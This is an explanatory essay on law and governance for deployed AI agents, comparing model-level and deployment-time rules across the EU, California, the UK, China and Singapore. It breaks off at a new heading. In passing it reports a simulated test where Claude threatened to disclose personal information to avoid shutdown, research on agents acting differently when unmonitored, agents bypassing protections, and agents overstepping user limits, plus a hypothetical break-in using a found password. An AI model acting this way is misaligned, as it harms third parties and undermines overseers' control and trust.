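# Rules for how deployed AI agents act, alongside rules for AI models

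## What a deployed AI agent is and what model rules leave uncovered

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human involvement. For example, an agent can book and pay for a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. Companies already use agents to write software and conduct business, and individuals use them for everyday errands.

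Much of the law on AI took shape before agents were widely used. The EU's AI Act, for example, was proposed in April 2021. Its rules for the most capable models, and those of SB 53, a 2025 California law, put their main duties on the company that develops a model, mostly before or at release. These are model-level rules. Deployment-time rules cover how an agent behaves, or how people supervise it, while it runs with access to real systems. They might set which payments need a manager's approval or who must be able to switch the agent off. Whether agents also need deployment-time rules depends largely on what an agent consists of, because the model's developer supplies only one of the parts.

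### The parts of an agent

An AI purchasing agent at a mid-sized manufacturer (an invented example) is built around a language model, which by itself can only turn text into more text. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain how other software lets such a model act. Before the user's request reaches the model, this software adds a block of text that the user never sees, called the system prompt. It contains standing instructions and lists each available tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs. A tool is another program, which the agent reaches through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers in a fixed format. When the model produces a properly formatted tool request, the surrounding software intercepts it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Some tools only retrieve information, such as the temperature in Atlanta,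 while others change the outside world, as when placing an order moves money and causes a warehouse to ship a box. Computer scientists call such changes side effects.

Memory consists of notes kept from one session to the next, such as which suppliers delivered late and what gloves cost last spring. Permissions are technically enforced rights to use a tool, a system, data or money. A permission can be narrower than the tool it applies to. For example, an ordering tool may be able to buy anything in a supplier's catalogue, while the agent has permission to spend only up to $5,000 an order. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into rights over data, inference, tools and actions, and note that traditional access control governs only the data.

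The developer trains the model. Most of the rest is up to the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, or to a software supplier working for it. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, reduce the deployer's choice to two settings, agency (what the system can do) and autonomy (how much it does without people). They treat the two as coupled, so the fewer people there are to correct errors, the less the system should be able to do.

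### One order, from start to finish

The purchasing manager types one sentence asking the agent to restock safety gloves for the quarter and spend no more than $5,000. The model drafts a plan and calls the inventory tool, which returns a count of 400 pairs. It retrieves past suppliers from memory, then starts another agent to collect quotes and gives it a short instruction, a web browser and an email account. This second agent is a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. The purchasing agent is its parent agent.

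The sub-agent writes to five suppliers. One supplier's own sales agent answers. The sub-agent sends a table of prices back to the parent agent, which picks an offer and calls that supplier's ordering API with a product number, a delivery address and payment details. The supplier's API calls the bank's. The parent agent enters the order in the ledger and reports that the gloves will arrive on Thursday.

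The line from the company through the parent agent to the sub-agent is a delegation chain. No person approved any step in it after the manager's one sentence. The sub-agent, like its parent, could have spent money unless someone had withheld the parent's permissions from it.

### What model-level rules do for this agent

If the model inside the purchasing agent is one of the largest on the market, SB 53 binds its developer. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller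 developers of such models may publish a less detailed report. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists this concession among the changes to the bill. The statute lets developers choose their own risk thresholds and tests, but a large developer must follow its own framework and may not make false statements about it.

In the EU, the AI Act places binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with systemic risk ("providers"). A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code's requirements. Every such provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must test how the model uses tools to pursue a goal over a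 series of actions, as well as how it answers single questions. The provider then compares the results with risk tiers, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and restricts or withholds the model if the risk is unacceptable. It continues monitoring after release.

So model-level rules do take account of agents, and the manufacturer benefits because the model it rents is less likely to assist a cyberattack and someone has tested it with tools. But if an agent spends $40,000 on the wrong gloves, the loss is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

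The AI Act also regulates whole systems, and most agents count as systems. Its heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that buys gloves does not obviously fit either category. But the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider credibly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, so a broadly marketed agent might count as high-risk. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027 and August 2028.

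### What appears only once the agent runs

In October the IT department connects the purchasing agent to the contract archive so that it can look up old terms. The agent can now disclose every price the company ever negotiated, although the model hasn't changed and its developer doesn't know about the connection. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on agents in use because testing before deployment does not account for what users and deployers do later, when they train a model further, connect it to outside services or structure its calls so that it pursues goals more effectively. As Gardhouse and colleagues observe, the AI Act classifies systems by intended use and models by capability, with training compute as a proxy, so a new permission can increase the risk without increasing anyone's legal obligations.

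Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's archive and to email suppliers. It reads what one supplier charges, which a confidentiality clause protects, and then emails a competing supplier to ask for a better price than that. Each step is permitted, but together they break the contract. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses cases like this to argue that leaks and breached information barriers depend on the sequence of actions, so nobody can find them by inspecting the steps one at a time. The argument is conceptual, with no estimate of how often such breaches occur, but it explains why even a carefully drawn-up list of permitted actions can miss them.

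According to *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the same deployment can comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, in one conversation and violate it in another, with identical code, prompt and model weights. This can happen because the model selects the tool, writes the request and words the reply to the customer during the conversation. Testers can score a model before release by attacking it with prepared prompts, but the score does not prevent violations when the agent later looks up a real customer's record.

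The length of a task matters too. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. The machine lost money. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved a good deal. When the same system was then installed at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Good results in one office evidently did not guarantee good results in another, though this was not a controlled comparison and the sums were small.

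Other agents add risks that no test of a single model would reveal. Desai and Riedl cite a book about flies that reached a price of $24 million on Amazon in 2011 as an example of a price war between two sellers' pricing programs. Chan and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another's trades, and warn that agents built on the same model may share weaknesses. Sub-agents add points of failure because each can malfunction or be attacked separately, and a person who stops the parent agent may leave its sub-agents running. In 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

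An agent changes after it is deployed. Its memory grows, the deployer rewrites its instructions, and the supplier of a tool changes how the tool works. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this supplier may have no role under the AI Act, since it provides neither a model nor an AI system. The Act then relies mainly on contracts to get information from the supplier.

### What counts as deployment

All of this can happen as soon as an agent runs with access to real systems, so a rule about agents should define deployment as running with that access. This includes a trial on live accounts and an agent used only inside the company that built it. Chan and colleagues also counted internal use, and thought it might deserve particular attention where banks or cloud companies build their own agents.

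Statutes often define deployment more narrowly. Under SB 53, to deploy a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. An AI developer that runs a purchasing agent on its own unreleased model therefore hasn't deployed that model under the statute. SB 53 has separate rules for such internal use. A large developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks of internal use, and the developer sends summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The glove buyer has no duties under SB 53, however it configures its agent, because it trained no frontier model. The AI Act comes closer to the practical meaning by defining a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority.

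### Where the idea came from

The idea of separate duties for running agents goes back to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that the assistant has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, the white paper proposed baseline practices for each party, including approval for some actions, automatic monitoring and the ability to interrupt an agent. It also held that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for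 every uncompensated direct harm.

Chan and colleagues followed in 2024 with three ways to find out where agents operate and who uses them: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Both papers are now dated, since Shavit and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and Chan and colleagues noted that agents sometimes struggled with simple ones. Their proposals were tentative, and neither group claimed to have tested them in practice.

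In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2026), a law professor and one of Chan's co-authors, draws on the economics of delegation and on agency law, the long-established rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent has information its principal lacks, and its authority is never fully spelled out. It may also serve someone else's interests or pass the work on. A principal can offer a human agent a bonus, watch the work or sue. Kolt doubts that such remedies carry over to software that feels no penalty and acts faster than anyone can follow, and calls instead for visibility into agents, liability for the people and companies behind them, and design that also serves the interests of third parties. Agency law applies here only by analogy, because the leading American restatement of it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense.

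### Both kinds of rule, or only one, or neither

The argument for combining model-level and deployment-time rules is that developers and deployers know different things. Model developers have the technical expertise but cannot foresee every set of tools and every workplace, while deployers know the workplace but often little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise rules built around models and systems, but concede that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, if the model itself is not stopped from reproducing sensitive training data, every company downstream has to build the same safeguard. Supporters of the combination still have to show that duties on deployers prevent losses that developers cannot prevent, at a price a glove buyer can pay. These duties protect nobody if deployers cannot carry them out, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that deployers may lack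 the timely information and the technical means to monitor or override an agent.

Despite the gaps described above, there is a case for relying mainly on model-level rules. In another Anthropic experiment, a simulated one, Claude had access to a company's email, learned that the leadership planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A spending limit would not curb such a tendency, but better training might, and for every deployer at once. However, anyone who would rely on the model alone must show that good behaviour in tests carries over to untested tools and settings. The evidence so far is discouraging. Research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite indicates that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not. Even a well-behaved model can leak the price in the contract archive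 if nothing in its instructions marks the price as confidential.

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, take the opposite view. They think ordinary software engineering and existing institutions, together with continued improvement in how developers train models, already constrain agents. In their example, Marla asks an agent for the best phonograph under $500. It finds one for $399, asks for her consent and orders it. Her bank can alert her to any transaction above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards. When Marla forgets to set a price limit and a different agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, her card company declines the payment. Sellers will refuse requests from an AI company whose agents cause too many returns. Desai and Riedl also object to Kolt's call for visibility, because APIs already make it possible to monitor AI agents,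 and to do so more effectively than one can monitor human agents. Existing law also provides some protection. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

This argument is strong for consumer card purchases. But spending limits, alerts and reversible payments are controls on a running agent, so much of the disagreement is about whether the law must require such controls or banks and sellers will provide them voluntarily. A credit limit that blocks one order for $24 million will let forty orders of $900 through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds that controls designed for predictable software cannot express a rule about a whole sequence of steps, such as the one the leaked price broke. Desai and Riedl acknowledge gaps in their own account. OpenAI's Operator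 agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without consulting the reporter who was testing it, and an agent running on the OpenClaw software deleted a security researcher's emails. They also leave open how to keep an agent loyal to its user when the company behind it has its own goods to sell. To show that no new duties are needed, they would have to establish that deployers use the available controls without being legally required to, and that equally good controls exist where no bank is involved.

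## Choosing who answers for an agent's actions

A law that requires spending limits or alerts on running agents must assign that duty to someone. Five parties could hold it for the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The model provider developed the model. The system provider built the agent around that model and sells it as a product. The hosting platform is the cloud company that rents out the computers the agent runs on. The manufacturer is the deployer, and the purchasing manager who types the requests is the user. One company can fill several of these roles, as when an AI developer sells an agent built on its own model and runs it on its own servers.

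### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can usually see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Test results, and patterns of misuse across many customers | How it trains the model, what its filters block, who may use it |
| System provider | The agent's design, error reports, often its logs | Standing instructions, built-in tools, approval screens, default permissions |
| Hosting platform | The customer's account, network traffic, computing use | Whether the agent's machine runs at all |
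| Deployer | The workplace, the connected systems, the agent's effects on them | Permissions, passwords, budgets, who supervises the agent |
| User | The request and the reported result | The wording of the request, and any approvals |

The main reason to bind the model provider is that it can fix a problem once for every customer. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, adds that model providers have the resources and technical expertise. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. But the model provider doesn't know that the manufacturer's IT department has connected the agent to the contract archive. If it published the model for anyone to download, it also can't see the agent's requests or withdraw the model. If it had to answer for every bad purchase, it would need to inspect its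 customers' businesses or charge all of them for the mistakes of the most careless.

The system provider decides what the agent may do by default, and a small firm will probably keep the defaults. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in the United States, software suppliers pushed risk management onto end users, who had no practical control over the risks. That is a good reason to place legal duties on the system provider. But a manufacturer that buys an agent can connect a new tool to it the next day, and a company that builds its own agent has no separate system provider to share the duty.

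A hosting platform matters most when nobody knows who runs an agent, because it has the customer's name and payment details and can shut down the machine the agent runs on. But the platform knows little about what the agent is for. An agent that buys gloves may look much like one that steals price lists, and a platform required to tell them apart would have to read its customers' traffic. Narrower duties suit platforms better, such as keeping account records and acting on credible complaints.

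Only the deployer knows both what the agent is for and what it can access. The deployer also profits from the agent's work, and an injured outsider can usually identify it. The objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it may lack the means to prevent harm. A firm with forty employees can revoke an agent's password, but it can't find out whether the underlying model tends to look for passwords.

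Users see the least of what an agent does, so it seems fair to expect them to give lawful instructions and to read an approval request before they click on it, but not to answer for steps that the agent never displayed. If the user is an employee, the employer usually answers anyway. The AI Act does not count someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes as a deployer.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

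The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission argues that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply. This guidance is not legally binding, and the Commission calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary". It has also invited bids for work on evaluating how safe and secure agents are.

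Some binding rules apply to agents whatever their risk class. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission thinks these prohibitions may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have covered agents intended to interact with people or to generate content. The glove agent writes to suppliers, so its system provider has to make sure that a human sales clerk who deals with it knows it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

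The Act gives model providers the duties that concern the model's general abilities. They must supply documentation to companies that build systems on their models and, if a model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

System providers carry most of the duties for high-risk systems. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, make it accurate, robust and secure, write instructions for its use, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. These duties are already law but do not yet apply, and they may never apply to the glove buyer.

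A deployer can also become a provider. If the manufacturer used a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, it would take on the system provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the 2026 amendments to the Act try to help such a company by requiring the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use.

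This exception may cover many cases. The Commission's draft guidelines give the provider of a general-purpose agent a reason to exclude high-risk uses, and the same exclusion could release it from the duty to cooperate. A customer that uses the agent for a high-risk purpose anyway becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with no right to help from the company that built the agent.

### Do deployers get the information they need?

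Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap in knowledge between the companies in this chain. A system provider depends on the model provider's assurances about how the model behaves and where it fails, but the model provider cannot foresee every workplace. So nobody can finish managing risk before release, and the companies closest to the agent have to continue with information they do not control. In their view, duties that rely on providers' disclosures do not solve this "many hands problem", in which each of several parties holds a piece of the responsibility. They mostly discuss the agents that face the most requirements under the Act, which are those that count as high-risk and run on a systemic-risk model.

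As a reading of the law, the claim holds, and even more clearly for everyday agents than for high-risk ones. The manufacturer would want to know whether the model behind its purchasing agent ignored limits during long tasks in testing, when the model provider changes the model, and whether other customers have had the same trouble. The model provider's documentation goes to the system provider. The Act guarantees the deployer instructions for use only if the system is high-risk, and the new duty to cooperate arises only when a change of purpose makes a system high-risk. For an ordinary purchasing agent, then, the manufacturer gets information only through a contract or publication. The reports that SB 53 requires concern catastrophes, so they would not cover these questions.

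It is less certain how much harm the gap does. Gardhouse and colleagues analyse legal texts and do not count how often deployers ask for information and fail to get it. A large bank can presumably bargain for more than a glove buyer can. Some of the missing information also does not exist yet. If the model provider has never seen the agent work with the contract archive, a duty to disclose will not reveal how it behaves there, though access for testing might. Deployers can also apply some controls without any insight into the model or its training. The manufacturer, for example, can cap orders at $5,000 and withhold the archive password.

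The finding therefore matters most for supervision that depends on judgment, such as noticing that an agent has started to behave strangely. A rule can require deployers to keep an agent within set permissions and budgets regardless of what their suppliers disclose. If the rule also requires deployers to understand the agent's weaknesses, it should require suppliers to disclose those weaknesses to them.

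### Autonomy is no excuse

AB 316, a law California enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Each of these parties might otherwise be tempted to use that defense. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the statute as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy relieves them of accountability.

Under AB 316, a plaintiff still has to prove a claim, such as negligence, and defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the share of blame that belongs to others. A manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do it. A jury may find the two arguments rather similar. AB 316 doesn't divide the blame between a model developer and a deployer. It may not affect a hosting platform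 that only rents out computers, because such a platform has not obviously developed, modified or used the AI.

The defence that a company could not have foreseen its agent's conduct could weaken with time. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. Each publicised incident makes it harder for the next defendant to claim surprise. Monroy's warning is a prediction about juries, not a legal rule.

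British regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute. On October 30, 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement on personal AI agents. They are the competition authority (CMA), the financial regulator (FCA), the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes each regulator's current work and how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. A joint statement cannot create new duties, but the existing laws are binding. On November 16 the four regulators sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

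In November the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services.

In *AI agents*, Neely (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying on October 8 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems, but it had found nobody in breach. It also conceded that current ways of training models are technically hard to reconcile with UK data-protection law, and it opened a six-week call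 for evidence to prepare guidance and a statutory code.

The British approach is limited to the four regulators' existing powers. A bank whose agent mishandles a customer's money immediately answers to a regulator, but a manufacturer whose agent overpays for gloves has probably broken no rule that any of the four enforces.

### Who enters a computer, and who means to

Agents cause more trouble for laws against hacking than for negligence law, because liability for hacking usually depends on what someone intended rather than on whether they took reasonable care. The main US federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, creates criminal offences and also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a plaintiff must show: the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without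 authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on how this law applies to an agent. The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the store. The user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before the launch to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

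Amazon sued Perplexity, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay away from Amazon. The court held that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity, regardless of what its customers had permitted. A 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling in Facebook's case against Power Ventures supported this view. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that ruling, a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

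The appeals court lifted the order. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to persons. The court wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Courts also read unclear criminal statutes in favour of defendants, and the judges feared that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

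The ruling is binding precedent in the western states, but it is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the district court. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Cooley adds that the result could differ if a company exercised more control over its agent or if the company's servers contacted the website directly.

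That second condition is awkward because, as the JOLT Digest points out, agents are moving from users' computers to AI companies' servers. Two agents could do the same shopping for the same person, but the law might treat the user as having entered the site in one case and the AI company in the other. A company could choose its design with that difference in mind. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against them and might try other claims. He also expects courts to scrutinise how much a supplier helps its users, with inconsistent results and high legal costs.

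The court decided the case on the question of access, so it did not have to settle whose intent counts. At the hearing, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, had asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. In Perplexity's case, a person at least wanted the assistant to go to Amazon's site. If an agent sent to buy gloves breaks into a computer without being told to, there may be no person who intended the break-in. The deployer only wanted the gloves, and the model provider may never have heard of the deployer. The law does not treat the agent as someone who can intend anything. As a result, a break-in that would be a crime if an employee did it on purpose may leave no one criminally liable when an agent does it.

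The UK and Singapore, like the United States, make a person's state of mind part of the offence. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires both an intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and Singapore's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to act knowingly. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, named the difficulty in the title of a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*.

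Legislators could require only recklessness, rather than intent, for criminal liability, or make companies criminally liable for whatever their agents do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, though this is still only a proposal. But a broad criminal rule would raise the Ninth Circuit's worry about ordinary users again. It seems better to keep criminal law for people who direct agents to do wrong or knowingly let them continue, and to handle the rest through civil duties that apply regardless of state of mind. A June 2026 executive order fits the criminal half of this approach. According to Baker McKenzie, it tells the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal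 or unlawful purpose.

### One break-in and five possible defendants

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to beat last quarter's price for gloves. The agent finds a wholesaler's customer portal, logs in with a password it found in an old email, and downloads the prices the wholesaler charges its other customers. Nobody told it to do this or noticed it doing so. The wholesaler discovers the intrusion and spends $60,000 investigating it.

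The loss is well above the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, and a password-protected portal is the kind of place the statute protects. But a claim would probably fail for lack of intent, whether a court decided that the manufacturer, the manager or the system provider had entered the portal. That could change if someone had known what the agent was doing. For example, if the manager had seen in the log that the agent was trying passwords and had let it continue because the prices were useful, a court could more easily find that the manager intended it to get in.

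In a California negligence suit, the wholesaler has a better chance. It would argue that the manufacturer left old passwords where the agent could read them and didn't limit which sites it could log in to. It would also argue that the model provider knew, or should have known, that its model tries passwords it finds. AB 316 stops both companies from blaming the agent's autonomy, but each can blame the other, and a court may divide the damages between them. Whether the agent was a defective product is a separate question for product-liability law. Proof may be the hardest part, because the wholesaler doesn't control any of the places where the evidence may be held. HaystackID, writing about the Perplexity ruling, notes that records of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and systems that an outside AI company controls.

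If the same thing happened in the EU, the authorities would have little basis to act against the manufacturer under the AI Act, since a purchasing agent is probably not high-risk. The provider of a model that posed systemic risk would have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risk of cyber offence. It could have done that properly and still have supplied this model, and a fine for failing to do it would not cover the wholesaler's costs. In the UK, the ICO could investigate if the downloaded files contained personal data, and it would not accept the agent's autonomy as an excuse.

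New deployment-time rules could bind any of the five. They could require the deployer to keep unneeded passwords out of the agent's reach, and to compensate outsiders for break-ins whether or not it was careless. The system provider could be required to ship the agent with logins to unfamiliar sites switched off, and the model provider to test for this behaviour and warn customers if it finds it. The hosting platform could be required to preserve its records and to stop the agent once the wholesaler complained. The manager asked only for cheaper gloves, so it is hard to think of a useful requirement for them beyond reporting the break-in once it was discovered.

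Of these rules, the deployer's duty to compensate would help the wholesaler most, because the wholesaler could recover its $60,000 without finding out which company's software had failed. The manufacturer could then try to recover the money from its suppliers, although their standard terms may well cap what they owe. But a small deployer may be unable to pay for a large break-in, and only the system provider and the model provider can repair the fault for the agent's other customers.

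## Setting limits on what an agent may do without approval

The manufacturer never decided whether its agent could log in to the wholesaler's portal. It could have forbidden such logins, required the manager's approval for them, or allowed them. Anyone who writes rules for agents has to make the same choice for many actions. If every action requires approval, people can receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

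### China's three classes of decision

On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make on its own. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

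In *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*, the lawyer Meng connects this with China's Personal Information Protection Law, which already gives people a right to refuse automated decisions. She thinks the final say goes further than that right, because agents carry out decisions as well as recommend them. She also points out that authorisation is often vague. A user may grant an agent access to a computer, and the agent then reads documents and keys that the user never had in mind. The glove buyer made a similar mistake when it gave its agent an archive of old emails with a password in it.

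The Opinions are a statement of policy, not a binding rule. Some secondary sources call them enforceable from July 15, 2026, but that date seems to belong to a set of measures on AI services that imitate human personalities. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that those measures took effect that day. The same three agencies helped to issue them, which may explain the mix-up. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* records the Opinions' adoption on May 8 and gives no date for their entry into force. In August, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* still found no dedicated rules for agents in China and described the Opinions as a policy document. Unless an official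 text shows otherwise, a company can't be penalised just for ignoring the three classes, although China's data-protection and cybersecurity laws already bind it.

Binding rules may follow, as a 2026 notice from the Standardization Administration of China commissions a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. Under the Opinions, agents in sensitive sectors would be subject to official filing and testing, while those for office work and entertainment would mostly be subject to self-assessment. The Opinions also explore a registration platform for agents.

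### Sorting actions by reach, reversibility and cost of error

The Opinions name the classes but do not explain how to tell which class an action belongs in. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), now in version 1.5, provides much of the missing test. Much like Safin and Balta, it separates what an agent can do, which it calls the action-space, from the agent's autonomy. The framework refers to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for its levels of human involvement. That paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

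IMDA lists about ten factors that make an agent riskier. For sorting individual actions, the most useful are reach, reversibility and the cost of an error. Reach covers which systems and people an action can affect, and whether the agent can change data or only read it. Reversibility is partly a legal matter, since an action that creates a contract is hard to undo even if the software has a cancel button. The cost of an error depends on the setting: a wrong payment usually does more harm than a wrong summary of a meeting. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

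| Action | Reach | Reversibility | Cost of an error | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the stock count | One internal system, read only | Nothing to undo | Low | Autonomous |
| Ask a known supplier for a quote | One outside company | A second email can correct it | Low, unless it reveals a confidential price | Autonomous, using a fixed form |
| Order gloves from an approved supplier | Supplier and bank | Usually possible until the goods ship | Up to $5,000 | Autonomous, within a weekly total |
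| Pay into a supplier's new bank account | Bank and an unfamiliar recipient | Often impossible | The whole payment | With authorisation |
| Log in to an unfamiliar site | Another company's computers | Impossible once data has leaked | Possibly a lawsuit | With authorisation |
| Sign a two-year supply contract | The company's legal obligations | Only if the supplier agrees | High | Only a person |
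| Extend the agent's own permissions | Any connected system | Uncertain | Hard to estimate | Only a person |

Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need approval. IMDA gives sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that could need a person's approval. If the company applied this literally, the manager would have to approve every email to a supplier. But a mistaken request for a quote does little harm, so the company can let the agent send it without approval, provided the form has no space for other suppliers' prices. IMDA also suggests approval for atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A similar check would catch an order for ten times the usual number of gloves, even from an approved supplier at a price under the cap.

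Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, used a similar method for its own IT support agent. According to the case study IMDA published, Dayos scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The third question is a useful addition, because requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer has no time to give it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. The case study shows that a company can sort actions this way, but it reports only $121,000 a year in saved licence fees and no error rates, so readers can't tell whether Dayos sorted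 them correctly.

### Limits in software and limits in the prompt

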